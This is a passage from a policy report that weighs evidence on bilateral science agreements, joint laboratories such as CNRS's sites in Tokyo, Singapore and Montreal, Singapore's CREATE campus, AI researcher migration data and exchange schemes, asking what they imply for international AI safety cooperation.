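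The number of papers published is evidence against the explanation that agreements simply selected stronger teams. Strong teams usually publish more papers as well as better ones, but the teams under agreements did not publish more. The agreements may have improved the work, or large teams may have put their effort into fewer, more visible papers. Distinguishing between these explanations would require following the same researchers before and after their grants.

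A cruder comparison from Austria also shows no sign of extra output. International projects funded by the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) produced an average of 5.4 publications each, compared with 5.8 for its stand-alone projects. The projects may have differed in size and subject, so the small gap means little. Still, a ministry has little reason to expect more papers from a joint grant than from a domestic one, especially as the partners must spend some time coordinating.

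### Energy patents and other comparisons between countries

The largest estimated effect comes from energy research. *International Technology Agreements for Climate Change*, an OECD working paper by Haščič, Johnstone and Kahrobaie (2012), uses patents from 33 OECD countries between 1970 and 2009 to test whether countries co-invented more if they belonged to an Implementing Agreement, a type of multilateral programme for energy technology. It covers co-inventions, which are patents with inventors in more than one country, in seven technologies for limiting climate change.

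Membership in the agreements had a significant effect on co-invention. Haščič and colleagues estimate that extending membership to other countries would increase co-invention by about 90 percent in wind power and fuel cells, and by more in biofuels, solar power and carbon capture.

These effects are large in percentage terms, but the underlying numbers may be small. If two countries share ten wind patents, a 90 percent increase means nine more. The estimate also assumes that countries outside the agreements would respond much as members did. Governments probably joined the wind agreement because they had engineers and companies working on wind, and a country with neither would have less to gain.

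The result is also hard to apply to a treaty between two countries because the agreements are multilateral. A country that joins a programme with ten members gains ten possible partners by signing once, while connecting all eleven countries bilaterally would take 55 treaties. A 90 percent increase across a whole network is therefore a poor guide to what Canada and South Korea, for example, could expect from a bilateral agreement.

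Nobody seems to have run a test of this size on bilateral science treaties, though researchers have applied difference-in-differences to related policies. Makkonen used it to study European Union enlargement and found that accession increased joint papers between old and new members, and particularly among the new ones. The increase began before the countries joined, perhaps because researchers were preparing for the funding they expected or because the countries were growing closer anyway. Accession also brings research money and free movement, which an ordinary science treaty does not.

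Waiving visas can increase joint research without any agreement. Starting in 2023, China waived visas in stages for visitors from selected countries, without requiring the same in return. Cai, Liu and Wang (2025) used the staggered dates to estimate the effect and found a significant increase in papers co-authored by Chinese and foreign researchers.

Researchers could apply the same method to science treaties by matching the signing dates in Rüffin's public dataset with publication records. The main difficulty would be that diplomatic relations often improve before a treaty is signed. This could increase joint work before the signing and make the treaty look more or less effective than it was.

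### Austria's travel grants

The most detailed evidence on ordinary bilateral agreements comes from an evaluation for Austria's science ministry. *Evaluierung der Forschungskooperationen im Rahmen der bilateralen wissenschaftlich-technischen Abkommen und Vereinbarungen* (Schuch, Smoliner and colleagues, 2013) covers research that Austria supports under agreements with about two dozen countries. The grants pay for travel and accommodation over two years. In 2011 the ministry spent about €471,000 on 240 projects, or roughly €2,000 each for an average of four trips. Applicants already needed funding for the research itself.

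Schuch and colleagues surveyed Austrian researchers who had taken part in the programme between 2002 and 2009 and received 472 replies, a response rate of between 27 and 34 percent. The survey had no control group, because everyone in the target group had been on a funded project, but it does show how strong selection can be. The programme mainly extended existing partnerships. Fifty-six percent of respondents had worked with their partner before the grant, in earlier projects or at the same institution, and another 31 percent had met them at a conference.

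Survey respondents also reported what they would have done if their application had failed. Twenty-one percent would have paid for the cooperation from their institution's own funds, 23 percent would have applied to another funder, and the remaining 56 percent could think of no alternative. At face value, about a fifth of the grants paid for cooperation that would have happened anyway.

Schuch and colleagues advise extreme caution with these answers, because people misremember or give the answer they think is expected of them. They included the question only because the ministry specifically wanted it. Another part of the survey suggests that wording matters a great deal. When respondents could tick several reasons for applying, only 20 percent ticked the lack of any other funding. Social Compass had a better source in its evaluation of the Australia-India fund, because it could find out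 what unsuccessful applicants had actually done.

The results look good but are hard to attribute to the agreements. Projects produced an average of 2.8 publications, though Schuch and colleagues think most of these should also be credited to the grants that paid for the underlying research. After the grant ended, 89 percent of respondents stayed in touch with their partner, 61 percent published with them again and half ran at least one follow-up project. Researchers who had worked with their partner before were more likely to continue, so some of the lasting partnerships began before the programme.

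Whether researchers already knew each other made no significant difference to the number of publications during the grant, although the statistical model explained only about 9 percent of the variation. This is mildly encouraging for a young field such as AI safety, because new pairs of researchers may be about as productive as established ones during a grant. They probably need more help to keep collaborating afterwards.

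The best sign that the Austrian grants started new collaborations comes from seven case studies. Three of the seven pairs had published nothing together before their project, and all seven published together during and after it. Their papers were mostly cited more than the average international paper with an Austrian author in the same field. But the evaluators chose these projects because reviewers had rated them especially promising, so the typical project probably did less well.

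Schuch and colleagues also question whether Austria needs a treaty for this kind of work. They recommend checking in each case whether a memorandum of understanding would be enough, since it takes less administration and is easier to end if researchers show no interest. Two governments that want to try a small AI safety programme could reasonably follow this advice.

### An audit of American agreements

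The US count covers many more agreements but gives less detail about each. *Federal Research* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, identified 575 science and technology agreements that seven federal agencies took part in during fiscal year 1997. More than 90 percent had led to research projects or related activities, which is hard to reconcile with European officials' complaints about empty shells.

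Part of the explanation is that the auditors counted even consultations among scientists and exchanges of data or staff as activity. The agreements were also of a different kind, with only 54 between the US government and another government and the other 521 signed by agencies. Agencies that sign for themselves probably have a specific project in mind more often than foreign ministries do.

The share of agreements that led to research ranged from 98 percent at NASA to 61 percent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to SSTI's *GAO Study of International S&T Agreements Available*, NIH had 44 agreements, so about 17 of them had produced no research. Officials told GAO that agreements often failed to produce research because one country's scientific priorities had changed or because funding was unavailable after the negotiations. Governments can reduce the risk of a funding shortfall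 by agreeing on a budget before they sign.

The American figures cannot show whether the activity was worth its cost because, according to SSTI, the federal government had no system for tracking what it spent as a result of the agreements. A high rate of activity also does not establish that the agreements caused it, since many of the scientists might have consulted each other anyway.

### Better measures for AI safety

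Papers and patents would be poor measures of AI safety research even with a perfect comparison group. Citations take years to build up, and by then the models in a study may no longer be in use. Some of the most useful findings are too dangerous to publish in full. Patents are even less suitable, because most safety researchers give their work away. Showing that a popular safeguard doesn't work may also do more good than publishing five papers that propose new ones.

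The table shows how a funder could record, from the first day of a project, whether tests are reused and flaws are repaired. It also lists three other measures.

| What to measure | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of tests | Count the outside teams that publish results from a project's test within a year of its release | Popular tests are not always good ones |
| Flaws fixed | Count the flaws that developers confirm and repair after the project reports them | Developers may keep repairs private |
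| Replication | Have the partner's team repeat an evaluation from written instructions, and record the result and the time taken | Both teams may make the same mistake |
| Access gained | List the models, computing power or data that each team could use only through its partner | A team may gain access and hardly use it |
| Skills gained | Set staff the same practical evaluation task before and after the project | Staff may improve through other work |

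Access and replication are probably the most informative measures for a bilateral programme. A good domestic grant can also produce useful tests and find flaws, but it can't provide access through a foreign partner. The Austrian survey asked similar questions, and about 20 percent of those who answered had gained access to important research infrastructure through their project, while 13 percent had obtained data or information that was difficult or impossible to get at home.

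A funder can also create a comparison group cheaply when it awards the grants. Suppose reviewers agree that eight proposals are excellent but cannot rank the next eight, and the funder has money for only four of those. It could choose the four by lottery and follow all eight borderline teams for three years. The four losing teams would show roughly what the winners would have done without a grant. Four teams in each group are enough to detect only a very large effect, so several pairs of countries would need to use the same measures and pool their results. They would also have to persuade the losing teams to keep reporting, which might require a small payment.

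## Joint laboratories

Many partnerships supported by Austria's travel grants led to no follow-up project. A joint laboratory can keep a partnership going for longer, because the partners commit staff and premises and can renew it for as long as it suits them both. France's National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS), a public body with about 35,800 employees, has more than 80 such laboratories in over 30 countries, according to *Une année avec le CNRS* (Lerolle, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). The first, a centre for mathematical modelling at the University of Chile, marked its 25th anniversary in 2025, and the partners renewed their agreement.

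### Founding, staffing and closure

CNRS calls these units International Research Laboratories. Each one links French institutions with those of a single foreign country at one site. It runs for five years at a time and must build on an existing collaboration. One of CNRS's scientific institutes proposes the laboratory, peer reviewers assess it, and the executive board decides whether to create it and later whether to renew it. According to CNRS's *International Research Laboratory (IRL)* (2023), reviewers treat the prospect of long stays at the site as essential and also consider how evenly the partners contribute. Negotiating the founding agreement takes about a year.

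The legal model comes from France, where CNRS and the universities run many laboratories together as "mixed" units. The laboratories abroad have the same legal framework, with one or more foreign organisations as joint supervisors, according to *International cooperation tools* (2025) from Insmi, CNRS's mathematics institute. In a mixed unit, each parent institution keeps its employees on its own payroll. A French researcher can therefore spend several years in Tokyo or Singapore without giving up a permanent post, and has a job to return to if the laboratory closes. Doctoral students and postdocs are less secure because their contracts depend on the grant or fellowship that pays them. Because the staff have different employers, the partners need to settle in advance who owns joint results.

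CNRS gives each laboratory only €75,000 to €100,000 over the five years, or €15,000 to €20,000 a year. This is slightly more than the €10,000 to €15,000 it gives an International Research Project, a lighter scheme for exchange visits, according to CNRS's *International cooperation*. One senior researcher on a foreign posting probably costs more in a year than the laboratory's whole five-year allowance. The partners also supply rooms, equipment and students, and CNRS adds money and staff when it creates a dedicated unit.

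Joint supervision also makes a laboratory harder to manage. The Cour des comptes, France's state auditor, found in *Le Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS)* (2025) that each parent institution of a mixed unit applied its own procedures, rules and computer systems. In 2019 the research ministry cancelled a €15 million project to give the units a single management system, against the advice of CNRS's president. These findings concern units in France, but a laboratory abroad has the same difficulties and must also comply with a second country's employment law.

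Closing a laboratory is fairly simple, because the partners can let the agreement expire. One partner can also leave while the others carry on, as happened in Tokyo.

### Tokyo, Singapore and Montreal

The Japanese-French Laboratory for Informatics (JFLI) in Tokyo grew out of joint computer science projects that CNRS and a Japanese funding agency supported from 2006 to 2008. The partners created a lighter joint structure in 2009 and turned it into a full International Research Laboratory in 2012. *Overview of JFLI* (Boudin, Piamrat and colleagues) lists the founding partners as CNRS, the university that is now Sorbonne University, the University of Tokyo, Keio University and Japan's National Institute of Informatics. Inria, the French computer science institute, joined in October 2012 and left in 2020. The remaining partners renewed the laboratory that year and again on 1 April 2026, according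 to the University of Tokyo (2026).

In 2024–25 JFLI had six French researchers, including two assistant professors on research leave and two postdocs with Japanese funding. Seventeen professors at the three Japanese institutions hosted them. Most of the people in the laboratory would be in Tokyo anyway, and the French side adds a small group whose members change every few years. The partners wanted a lasting structure partly to ease what they call the "n-year" project problem, which arises because grants run out after a fixed number of years. Members still have to apply for grants, but they can apply as part of a group that funders already know.

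IPAL, the Image and Pervasive Access Lab in Singapore, started even smaller. CNRS seconded one full-time researcher there in October 1998, according to Asia Research News. The collaboration became a CNRS research group in 2000 and a full laboratory in 2007, according to IPAL's own history. Its founding partners are CNRS, the National University of Singapore and A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency. Three French universities are also members. At one point in its early years, the lab had four French researchers and two postdocs, all paid by France. Its third renewal has three co-directors and involves more than 35 research staff from the founding partners, according to IPAL.

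IPAL has also changed its research focus. When the partners renewed it for 2015 to 2018, it concentrated on information technology for health and wellbeing, according to a presentation by IPAL (2016). In 2019 they extended the agreement by two years to prepare a new AI programme starting in 2021.

The youngest of the three is the International Laboratory on Learning Systems (ILLS) in Montreal. Its French partners are CNRS, Université Paris-Saclay and CentraleSupélec, and its Canadian partners are McGill University, the École de technologie supérieure and the AI institute Mila. McGill University (2022) announced the laboratory on 26 April 2022. *ILLS International Laboratory on Learning Systems* (RNSR, 2023), the laboratory's entry in the French register of research units, lists Pablo Piantanida of CNRS as director from January 2022. With the usual five-year term, the laboratory's first renewal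 would be due around the end of 2026.

CNRS's own reviewers assess these laboratories, but there seems to be no published evaluation of IPAL or JFLI. Their renewals show that the partners still want them, but this is weaker evidence of good research than it seems, because diplomacy can keep a laboratory open, like a science treaty, whatever it produces. France's research minister attended the Tokyo signing just before a visit by President Macron, when few officials would have wanted to close a laboratory.

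All three laboratories work on subjects close to AI safety. JFLI has no safety theme, but some of its members study software verification, including formal proofs. According to Mila, ILLS aims to understand how AI achieves its results, and one of its five themes is robust autonomous systems. IPAL followed one of its annual workshops with a day on explainable AI, according to Voilah's *The IPAL joint lab on Artificial Intelligence*. Much of this counts as AI safety research under a broad definition, but these themes contribute little under a narrower one, such as testing whether a general-purpose model does what its developers intend. Individual members may still publish on safety even if their laboratory has no theme for it.

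### Singapore's CREATE campus

Singapore pays foreign universities to set up centres in the country. The National Research Foundation (NRF), a department of the prime minister's office, set up the Campus for Research Excellence and Technological Enterprise (CREATE) in 2007. Ten foreign institutions now have centres there, according to NRF's *CREATE Symposium 2026* (2026). Three are American, one is Chinese, and six come from middle powers: Cambridge, Imperial College London, ETH Zurich, the Technical University of Munich, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and CNRS. After its first ten years, the campus supported more than 400 research staff from overseas partners and nearly 300 graduate students, according to OpenGov Asia.

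*Leading CNRS project on hybrid AI launched in Singapore* (Stenvot, 2021) put the budget for research projects at S$100 million to S$120 million a year. In its 2026 call, NRF offered up to S$25 million for a project of up to five years, several times what a French and a Japanese team can receive together under their agencies' joint call.

In return, NRF keeps a good deal of control. The terms, which the University of Cambridge circulated to its departments in *Restricted call*, require one lead researcher from a foreign centre and one from a Singaporean institution. Visiting leaders must spend 20 percent of the project, or twelve months out of five years, in Singapore. Staff on the grant should work at CREATE. The host institution owns the equipment it buys but must keep it on the campus and let others use it, and NRF can reassign it when the project ends. A licensing office chosen by NRF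 manages any intellectual property, though the institutions agree among themselves who owns it.

These are reasonable terms for a government that pays most of the costs. They also mean a foreign partner takes home trained people, contacts and papers, while the facilities stay in Singapore. A proposal has to show how it could serve Singapore's strategic priorities, which include "AI and Computing", so an AI safety team could apply.

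CNRS opened its first foreign subsidiary on the campus in 2019. The largest AI project there is DesCartes, which began in late 2021 and combines AI with physical models to help run a city. Stenvot reported a five-year budget of €35 million and plans for about 30 doctoral students, 50 postdocs and more than 80 academics. Nanyang Technological University's *New S$56 million hybrid AI programme* (2021) gave the equivalent sum in Singapore dollars. In 2026 NRF described the funding as S$30 million plus over S$16 million in contributions, so either the project shrank or the organisations counted contributions differently. DesCartes's best-known product is a simulation of the Marina Bay district that can trace a chemical leak and recommend evacuation routes. NRF calls the project's simulations "trustworthy", but the main test for them is whether they model pollution accurately, which is a different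 problem from keeping a general-purpose AI system under control.

Another CREATE project, IN-CYPHER, is closer to AI safety in its methods. Imperial College London and Nanyang Technological University use AI to search medical devices and hospital software for security flaws. They have built a laboratory version of an automated insulin system and a simulated hospital where they can study attacks without endangering patients. NRF reports that the researchers have found more than a hundred vulnerabilities, which manufacturers can then fix before anyone is harmed. The project aims to secure medical technology rather than AI itself, but an AI safety laboratory could copy its approach by building realistic settings in which to attack AI agents.

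The newest French-Singaporean AI work is on robots. A four-year project called Embodied AI began on 1 January 2026 with three French laboratories and teams from three Singaporean universities, according to LIRMM's *Launch of the CNRS–Singapore international project “Embodied AI”* (2026). It focuses on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Their mistakes can injure people, so safety tests would fit well into the project.

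Evidence on whether CREATE is worth its cost is thin. JST (2022) interviewed policymakers and researchers about Singapore's research system and credited the country's rise to bold, steadily funded national policies, including the recruitment of leading foreign scientists. It is hard to tell how much of that credit belongs to CREATE, which is only one campus. The centres mostly report totals. Cambridge's centre has supported over S$160 million of research since 2013 and published more than 800 papers, or about S$200,000 per paper. It also reports 20 patent filings and five active spin-off companies, but there is no comparison group for any of these figures.

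### The case for a joint AI safety laboratory

AI safety would benefit from teams that stay together. Somebody has to maintain a set of tests after the paper comes out, and evaluators get better at working on unfamiliar models with practice. On a three-year grant, a team may break up just as it becomes good at this. A joint laboratory can give permanent researchers a reason to keep working together through several grants, though it can't guarantee its junior staff a job.

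Shared equipment is a weaker reason for AI safety teams to set up a joint laboratory. In March 2025, European XFEL (2025), which operates a large X-ray laser in Schenefeld, Germany, announced a CNRS laboratory on its site, with places for five senior scientists from French institutions in the first year. The scientists have to work there because the laser can't be moved. Two AI safety teams can use the same computing cluster from different countries, so they don't need to share a building. But if a developer allowed outsiders to examine an unreleased model only in a controlled room, two governments would have good reason to put their researchers there together.

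IPAL offers a partial precedent for sensitive work. According to IPAL's *News, talks, workshops and events*, the laboratory hosts a five-year AI programme under an agreement that the French and Singaporean defence ministries signed in 2023. An academic laboratory can evidently host such a programme, but the ministries needed their own agreement.

Joint laboratories take years to set up. IPAL began with one seconded researcher and became a formal laboratory more than eight years later, and the Tokyo partners founded theirs six years after their first joint projects. Any AI models chosen for study at the start would be long out of date by then. The partners were doing research together all along, so the delay matters less than it might seem. But two countries with no history of joint safety work shouldn't expect a laboratory to produce much quickly.

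Control by the host country could cause more trouble in AI safety than in most fields. A joint team might find a serious flaw in a model that the host country's companies sell or its ministries use. The host government may want to delay publication, and if it also pays the rent and owns the computers, the visitors have little leverage. The founding agreement should therefore specify who decides on disclosure and how long they may take. Equal funding would give the visiting side more influence, but every major decision would then need two approvals.

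The shortage of senior people is probably the most serious objection. If a country has 15 researchers able to lead a safety team, posting three abroad full time would take a fifth of them away from its universities and AI safety institute. Under a rule like CREATE's, those three would together spend three working years abroad over a five-year project, instead of fifteen. Part-time residence is much easier to sustain, but junior staff would often work without their foreign supervisor in the building.

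Adding a safety team to an existing laboratory avoids some of these costs because the partners already have an agreement, premises and a way to post staff. They mainly need to agree on a new subject, though even that can be slow, as IPAL's two-year extension showed. Montreal's approaching renewal is one opportunity, but JFLI in Tokyo may be a better one because it already has people working on verification. Two of its partners, Sorbonne University and the National Institute of Informatics, also worked together on the compliance project in the French-German-Japanese call of 2019. France and Japan have a joint call that mentions loss of human control. With a grant from that call, two or three French safety researchers on long postings could start work in Tokyo without waiting for a new laboratory.

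## Where AI safety researchers work and move, and what exchange programmes do

Joint AI safety laboratories are hard to staff because there are too few senior people, and the same shortage limits every other kind of exchange. A country that sends its best researchers to a partner may lose them to that partner. How much this should worry a ministry depends on how many researchers move and where they go. There are plenty of data on AI researchers in general, though the sources often disagree, but very few on safety researchers.

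### Conference papers, career profiles and visas

One way to measure talent flow, the movement of trained researchers between countries, is to trace the careers of researchers with papers at a leading AI conference. Analysts look up where each researcher took a first degree, did graduate work and works now, and treat the country of the first degree as the country of origin. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, a 2023 update from the American think tank MacroPolo, found that the United States was still the top place for such researchers to work.

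Researchers can also use the same method to follow named people over time. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one.

A conference paper is good evidence that someone does research, but counts based on these papers miss researchers who join a company and stop publishing. This matters for AI safety because companies keep some of their safety work private.

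Career profiles cover many more people. LinkedIn counts a migration when a member changes the location on their profile, for example from Paris to London, according to *LinkedIn data*, a methods note from OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD says members count as AI talent if they list at least two AI engineering skills or have held an AI job. This definition is loose, so someone who has taken two online courses can count as much as a professor.

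Coverage also varies by country. OECD.AI normally requires LinkedIn to cover at least 40 percent of a country's workforce, but it makes an exception for India, which falls short. A stricter dataset, from the company Zeki, includes only people who have contributed to AI research, datasets or new models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses it to count AI "authors and inventors". The dataset omits China and lists more people in Singapore (6,610) than in Japan (6,280). Japan has about twenty times Singapore's population and a far larger research system, so Zeki must be missing many Japanese researchers.

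People also tend to update their profiles late. Zeki keeps them at their last known location until they do, as Stanford HAI explains in its appendix, and smooths the figures over twelve months. It is therefore most likely to miss the most recent moves.

Visa records track migration without relying on what people write about themselves. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European technology think tank Interface, cites provisional French figures showing that long-term talent visas fell by 7.9 percent in 2025 and those for salaried workers by 15.9 percent. But these categories include many people outside AI. The figures also omit Germans who move to Paris, because they need no visa, and French researchers who leave France.

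### Gains and losses in 2025

The table compares the two kinds of career data for nine middle powers and the United States. Zeki's net flow is arrivals minus departures, averaged over twelve months. The averages appear to be monthly, so the next column multiplies them by twelve. Where the table gives two LinkedIn figures, they come from conflicting charts in the same Stanford HAI chapter.

| Country | AI authors and inventors | Net flow (Zeki average) | Approximate net flow per year | LinkedIn net migration per 10,000 members |
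|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 34,370 | +5.17 | +62 | +1.04 or +0.62 |
| France | 18,820 | +0.08 | +1 | +0.16 |
| Japan | 6,280 | 0.00 | 0 | no figure |
| Australia | 14,540 | −1.75 | −21 | +1.79 or +1.77 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | −1.75 | −21 | −0.35 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −2.42 | −29 | +0.17 or +1.09 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | −2.58 | −31 | +1.36 or +0.90 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −7.08 | −85 | +1.23 or +0.07 |
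| India | 50,460 | −16.92 | −203 | −1.28 |
| United States | 220,520 | +26.00 | +312 | +1.22 or +0.92 |

Australia, Germany, Singapore and Canada lost people according to Zeki and gained them according to LinkedIn. Both could be right, because a country can lose researchers while gaining engineers who build products. Zeki counts a narrower group, which is closer to the people a safety programme would want.

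Most of these flows are also very small. Canada's loss of about 85 people is 0.3 percent of its total, and Germany's loss is 0.06 percent of its total. A few dozen late profile updates could turn Germany's loss into a gain. Britain's gain is a little more certain because it appears in both sources. Canada's loss deserves some attention because the country had a strong inflow around 2020.

India's net loss of talent is the clearest result. Both sources show it for 2025, and the OECD also found a net outflow in 2024. Yet Stanford HAI's policy chapter describes India as turning from a net exporter of talent into a net absorber, probably because India's losses have shrunk sharply but not yet disappeared.

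The largest change is in the United States, where the average net gain fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89 percent since 2017 and 80 percent in the last year. The accompanying chart plots net flow, which can fall because fewer people arrive or because more leave. Stanford HAI reports elsewhere that both inflows and outflows have been declining, so most of the recent fall probably came from fewer arrivals.

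Late updates may exaggerate the decline, but other evidence suggests that much of it is real. Cross-border moves by people with doctorates fell by 19 percent in a year, and English-speaking destinations lost ground to continental Europe, according to the consultancy BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026). Interface studied profiles of 1.6 million AI workers from the data company Revelio Labs and found that, for the first time in the period it studied, more were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way.

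Interface used a language model to sort workers by how technical their jobs were, and its classifications matched human judgment on 80 of 100 test profiles. That is accurate enough to compare large countries but not to study small groups of specialists. Interface also found that the share of Germany's AI workers with a German university degree rose from 46 to 49.8 percent in about a year, which could mean that Germany is keeping more of its graduates or that fewer foreigners are coming.

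A ministry would most like to know what share of its departing researchers go to the United States. Stanford HAI's country figures don't show this, because a Canadian who moves to London counts the same as one who moves to San Francisco. India is a partial exception, since the United States has been the main destination for its AI researchers.

If the United States gained only about 312 people from the whole world in 2025, its net gain from most individual middle powers was probably small. But each person counts equally in net figures, so a country that lost ten leading scientists to California and got back ten recent graduates would have a net flow of zero.

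### How many people work on AI safety

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. The post lists the organisations in the field and adds up their staff, so it probably misses academics who spend only part of their time on safety.

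Zeki counts 658,000 AI authors and inventors outside China, about 1,100 for every full-time technical safety researcher. The two counts use different definitions, but safety researchers would be a very small minority even if either count were far off. A middle power with 5 percent of these safety researchers would have 30. If three of them took jobs abroad, it would lose a tenth of its capacity, but the national figures above would barely change.

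The field looks larger when measured by papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, also on LessWrong, used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. It identified 2,328 safety papers, whose share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. Some of the increase may come from authors relabelling older kinds of work as safety research. Still, most papers have several authors, so the number of people who have worked on at least one safety paper is probably in the thousands.

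Researchers outside the group of 600 specialists are also worth inviting to exchange programmes. A statistician or software-verification researcher who has written one safety paper may need only a few months with an experienced team to start working on safety regularly.

The best data on where AI safety researchers work come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that 30 percent of AI safety articles had authors at American organisations, 18 percent at European ones and 12 percent at Chinese ones. The Chinese figure is probably too low, because the count excludes articles published only in Chinese. Safety articles made up about 2 percent of all AI research, far below the recent share at the three conferences. This gap is less surprising because the conference figure is for 2026 and covers a much more selective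 set of papers.

Any such count also depends on what qualifies as safety. ETO acknowledges that there is no standard definition, so it wrote its own with help from specialists. A broad definition favours countries with many researchers in fairness, robustness or explainable AI, while a narrow one favours countries whose researchers study how advanced models might escape human control.

None of the five institutions that published the most AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 is in a middle power, according to ETO's *AI safety*. Carnegie Mellon University published 646, Tsinghua University 588, the Chinese Academy of Sciences 494, MIT 452 and Stanford 445. In the earlier study, Oxford entered the top ten when ETO counted only highly cited articles. Britain is probably the strongest middle power in the field. Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* says the country is gaining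 influence through its growing group of AI safety organisations.

ETO's headline figures don't show how often researchers from different countries, for example Canada and Korea, write safety papers together. For trends in collaboration between countries, ETO directs readers to a separate tool, the Country Activity Tracker. The national shares can't be used to measure this collaboration, because an article with authors in Germany, Britain and the United States counts towards both the European and the American share, and two countries with large shares may hardly work together.

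The data on movement are worse, because none of these trackers follows AI safety researchers from country to country. Nobody can say whether Canada or Australia gains or loses them. The conference study's website lets users browse every paper it classified, so a research assistant could fill this gap at little cost by looking up the authors' employers once a year. The results would show who writes with whom and who has moved, but the assistant would have to phone or email anyone who had stopped publishing.

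### What exchange schemes pay for

Exchange schemes differ mainly in whether they pay for a trip, a posting or a researcher's whole project. Under India's Scheme for Promotion of Academic and Research Collaboration (SPARC), an Indian institution and a foreign one apply together for a joint project, and their plan must include visits totalling two to eight months. Foreign academics come to India to teach and do research, and Indian students spend time in laboratories abroad.

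The minimum is useful because it prevents a team from spending the money on one conference and a signing ceremony, but visits can still be short. A project could meet a two-month minimum with four two-week trips. That is enough time to plan a study or teach a course, but not for a student to learn how to run a difficult evaluation, for which eight months would be plenty. For AI safety, it would be better to require each visitor to repeat one of the host's experiments before going home.

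The AI Metascience Fellowships, which funders in Britain, Canada and the United States set up together, gave far more money per person. Each of the 29 researchers received up to £250,000, for a total of at most £7.25 million. Metascience is the study of how science works, and the fellows examine how AI is affecting research. Their field is closely related to AI safety, and a safety programme could use the same design.

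The fellows meet at a shared summer school. This is little contact for the money, but it brings together people at a similar career stage who might otherwise never meet. A cohort of 29 contains 406 possible pairs, so if one pair in fifty later worked together, the school would have led to about eight partnerships, some of them between countries. Joint calls, by contrast, usually require applicants to have a foreign partner already.

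A summer school is a poor way to pass on practical skills. Researchers learn to test models largely by working beside someone who already does it and noticing which results that person distrusts and why. A posting of three to six months allows time for this. The student scheme between Canada and South Korea comes closest to that length, although safety teams would want to send experienced staff as well. Several AI safety institutes have promised to exchange staff.

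### Who stays in touch and who returns

Short visits seem to help sustain partnerships, as they did under Austria's travel grants, though many of those partnerships predated the grants. The visits lasted days or weeks and the researchers kept their jobs at home, so there was little risk that they would emigrate.

Long stays abroad carry a greater risk of emigration. The Chinese researchers that Sheehan and Zhuang traced had established careers in the United States, and very few left over six years of poor relations between the two governments. People with a good job, a home and perhaps a family in a country mostly stay there. A doctorate abroad is therefore much more likely to end in emigration than a six-month posting mid-career.

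The Fulbright programme, which began in 1946, tries to prevent this by requiring most foreign students on its grants to spend two years at home before they can get an American work visa or permanent residence. The United States runs the programme with many partner countries through binational commissions. *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2016) used the two-year requirement as a natural experiment. It compared foreign scientists who had taken American doctorates on Fulbright grants with similar scientists who were free to stay.

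In one study, working outside the United States reduced the research output of scientists from poor countries, but there was little sign of a loss for those from rich ones. Researchers who return to Canada, Germany or South Korea, where they can expect a decent laboratory, may therefore lose little, but a rule that forces people home to India could waste some of their training. The scientists in the study trained before the current AI boom, though. A safety researcher who returns from California today may lose access to computing power and unreleased models, which would harm their work more than a move did in most fields.

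Emigration also has some benefits for the country the researcher leaves. Scellato, Franzoni and Stephan (2015), in *Migrant Scientists and International Networks*, used a survey of scientists in 16 countries and found that migrants and returnees had larger international networks than colleagues with no experience abroad. Part of this difference is selection, since sociable and ambitious people are more likely to move. But the finding suggests that a Korean researcher who settles in London could still be useful to South Korea if someone there stays in touch and has money for a joint project.

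### Visas, pay and security clearance

A secondee keeps an employer at home, which complicates visas because many work permits assume a local employer. The host may have to use a special exchange route or put the visitor on its own payroll. Both are possible, but a three-month posting is hard to justify if it takes four months to arrange. Any partner who needs to work in the United States has a bigger problem. In September 2025 the American government announced an additional $100,000 fee for the H-1B, the visa employers use to sponsor skilled foreign workers. That is far more than most exchange schemes would spend on a visit.

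Trade agreements can do more to help researchers move between countries than science treaties, whose visa provisions are weak. The European Union and India concluded a free trade agreement in January 2026, along with a separate framework on mobility. According to Interface, the framework sets out legal pathways for Indian professionals in 17 service sectors, including information technology and research and development. Once the framework is in force, it may help an Indian safety researcher moving to Munich more than any science agreement between Germany and India.

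Differences in pay are harder to fix. Interface cites a median salary for software professionals of $12,000 in India and $131,450 in the United States, about eleven times as much. An Indian researcher can't live in Munich or London on an Indian salary, so the host has to pay an allowance. If the allowance is generous, the researcher faces a steep pay cut on returning home. A bonus paid six months after the return would help a little, but no research funder can close the pay gap.

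The differences in public-sector pay between Britain, Canada, Germany and Australia are small enough for an allowance to cover. The gap with company pay is harder to cover, because companies have offered some AI researchers millions of dollars. A government institute that trains good evaluators is also preparing them for much better-paid jobs at these companies.

Waiting for security clearance can take up much of a short posting. Governments usually check several years of an applicant's history, which takes longer if the applicant spent those years abroad. If clearance takes three months, a researcher on a six-month secondment spends half of it unable to join the sensitive work. Some hosts may not clear foreign nationals. The simplest solution is to plan the visit around open-weight models and publishable research. A secondee can learn most of the skills that way, but will learn less if the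 host's best work is all classified.

The home employer also has to manage without the researcher during an exchange. Large universities can hire a temporary replacement, but few people are available to hire in AI safety. Two institutes could swap staff for the same period so that neither is short-handed, although the newcomers would need several weeks before they could contribute much.

### Which losses matter more

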